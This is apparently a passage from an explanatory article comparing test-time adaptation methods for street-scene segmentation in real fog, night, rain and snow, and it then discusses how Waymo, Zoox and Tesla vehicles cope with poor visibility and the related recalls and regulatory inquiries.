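| Tent, first round | 69.0% | 40.2% | 60.1% | 57.3% | 56.7% |
| Tent, tenth round | 61.8% | 29.8% | 51.9% | 47.8% | 47.8% |
| CoTTA, first round | 70.9% | 41.2% | 62.4% | 59.7% | 58.6% |
| CoTTA, tenth round | 70.8% | 41.0% | 62.8% | 59.7% | 58.6% |

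Replacing the statistics lowered the score in every condition, by almost seven points in fog. The network has only one layer that the method can correct, and a single image gives a poor estimate of that layer's statistics. Tent made almost no difference in the first round, but the score then fell steadily, losing about ten points at night and in snow by the last round. Errors therefore build up in real weather as well as on simulated streams.

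CoTTA gained 1 to 3 points and largely kept those gains over nine more passes through the same conditions, but it did not improve further.

Newer methods score higher. In their survey, Maharana and colleagues list averages of 60.3% for RMT (2023), a teacher-student method that also uses a little information from the original training data, and 62.2% for Hybrid-TTA (2025), which chooses how to fine-tune the network for each image. Hybrid-TTA reached 74.2% in fog, 45.5% at night, 66.0% in rain and 63.2% in snow, gains of 5 to 6 points in each. It also runs about 20 times as fast as comparable methods. The survey's scores for Tent and CoTTA are one or two points higher than those from the original tests, so a one-point difference between methods means little.

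### Comparing the gains with those in simulations

We can't use ACDC to calculate exactly what share of the lost accuracy adaptation recovers. Each of its bad-weather images is paired with one of the same place in fair weather, but Assion and colleagues point out that the fair-weather images have no labels, so we can't score the network on the same streets in clear conditions.

A limit is still possible. Hybrid-TTA reached 74.2% in fog, so the same network would presumably score at least that much on those streets in clear weather. If so, the shares recovered are at most these:

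| Method | Fog | Night | Rain | Snow |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| CoTTA, first round | 35% | 3% | 19% | 12% |
| Hybrid-TTA | – | 15% | 43% | 34% |

No limit is given for Hybrid-TTA in fog because its own score is the reference there. Hybrid-TTA's shares are lower than the about 60% that the best methods recovered in simulated snow on ImageNet-C, and CoTTA's are much lower. CoTTA gained 10 points in snow and 14 in fog on CIFAR-10-C, but only about 2 points in each on ACDC.

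The difference can't all be attributed to real weather, because the tasks and metrics also differ, and SegFormer lacks the batch normalization layers that account for most of the gain on CIFAR-10-C. CoTTA also did not improve the accuracy of a ViT-Base on ImageNet-C's fog images, so the type of network probably explains at least part of CoTTA's small gain on ACDC.

Real weather also degrades images in ways that the simulations leave out. Wet roads reflect headlights, settled snow covers kerbs and lane markings, and fog hides the far end of a street almost completely. A segmentation network still has to label these pixels. Night has the lowest scores and the lowest shares, perhaps because the camera captures little light and because headlights and street lamps change the appearance of everything they illuminate.

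Adaptation worked under the same conditions on the real photographs in DAWN and ACDC as in the simulations. Computing new statistics from the test images helped a batch-normalized ResNet-50 that could use a whole test set, and harmed a transformer that received one image at a time. The amount of accuracy recovered differed between the photographs and the simulations, and the photographs are too few and too different from each other to determine it.

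### Vehicles on the road

Companies that run driverless cars handle bad weather with much more than an image classifier. Waymo, which operates driverless taxis in several US cities, described its winter preparations in *Creating an all-weather Driver* (2025). Its cars combine cameras, radar and lidar, which measures distance with laser light. Heated, self-cleaning housings keep the sensors clear. The company had collected data from tens of thousands of miles of driving in snow, in places such as Upstate New York and Michigan's Upper Peninsula, and used it to train its software. It also tests on closed courses and in simulations.

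A car with several types of sensors depends less on its cameras. Maharana and colleagues note that fog may degrade a camera's images while leaving lidar largely unaffected, though rain adds noise to both. If the lidar detects a solid object ahead, the car can brake even when the camera's classifier mislabels it.

Waymo's software recognises snow, slush, ice and normal road surface, and the car adjusts its speed, acceleration and braking to match. Waymo trains its models on snow in advance, and it describes real-time changes only to the driving, not to a network's parameters. Waymo gives no error rates, so it is unclear how much accuracy the cameras lose in snow or how much of it the training restores.

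Smoke led another company, Zoox, to issue a recall in July 2026. On June 20, one of its driverless taxis in Las Vegas encountered thick smoke that hid an active fire scene, where cones did not yet block the road. The car braked sharply and stopped, and a remote employee backed it out (Quartz, 2026). It had no passengers, nobody was hurt, and Zoox said it had found no other similar events.

Zoox recalled 105 vehicles whose software might not detect and respond to heavy smoke, according to *Part 573 Safety Recall Report 26E044* (2026), which it filed with the US National Highway Traffic Safety Administration (NHTSA). NHTSA (2026) warned in its summary that a car might enter an area of low visibility and crash or get in the way of firefighters. Zoox fixed the problem with a software update.

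Smoke scatters light much as fog does, but this failure differs from the ones in the experiments because the car had to recognise the smoke itself as a reason to stay away. An adaptation method that restored the contrast of objects behind the smoke would not have made the car do that. If the software that detects smoke shared its features with an adapted classifier, adaptation might even remove some of the evidence that visibility was poor.

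In the largest case, the US regulator NHTSA was investigating crashes in poor visibility with Tesla's "Full Self-Driving" software switched on, according to 快科技's *NHTSA施压特斯拉交出“雷达拯救我们”文件* (2026), a Chinese news item of July 22 that relays a report by the US site Electrek. The inquiry covered about 3.2 million cars and nine crashes, one of them fatal. Sun glare, fog or airborne dust had degraded the cameras' view in these crashes.

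As of that date, the inquiry was in engineering analysis, the last step before the regulator either closes a case or seeks a recall. The regulator had given Tesla until August 12 to answer 24 requests for information. In one, it asked whether an internal document, whose title translates as "Radar saves us", showed that Tesla knew of weaknesses in a system without radar. Tesla had announced in 2021 that it would remove the forward radar from its Model 3 and Model Y and rely on cameras.

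Nine crashes can justify an inquiry, but they cannot show how accurate a classifier is in fog, because classification is only one of the steps that can fail before a crash. The camera may fail to record an object, and glare can blind it so completely that no classifier could help. The software may also miss or mislabel the object, the planning program may react badly to a correct label, or a supervising driver may step in too late.

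Crash counts also mean little without the distance driven. If fog accounted for 1% of the miles and 5% of the crashes, the risk per mile in fog would be five times the average. Companies also withdraw cars in the worst conditions, which makes the comparison harder. Waymo says it sets guidelines for when its vehicles operate according to local conditions, so its record would contain few trips in the weather where cameras are most likely to fail.

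A company could measure the effect of adaptation on real roads without letting the adapted classifier control a car. It would record camera frames and run the classifier on them with and without adaptation. People would need to label only the frames where the two versions disagree, because the others can't affect the difference in accuracy. If the versions disagreed on 800 of 10,000 foggy frames, and the adapted one was right on 500 of those and the unadapted one on 200, adaptation would have raised accuracy by 300 frames in 10,000, or 3 percentage points. Frames from the same street resemble each other, so the recordings would have to cover many streets and foggy days.
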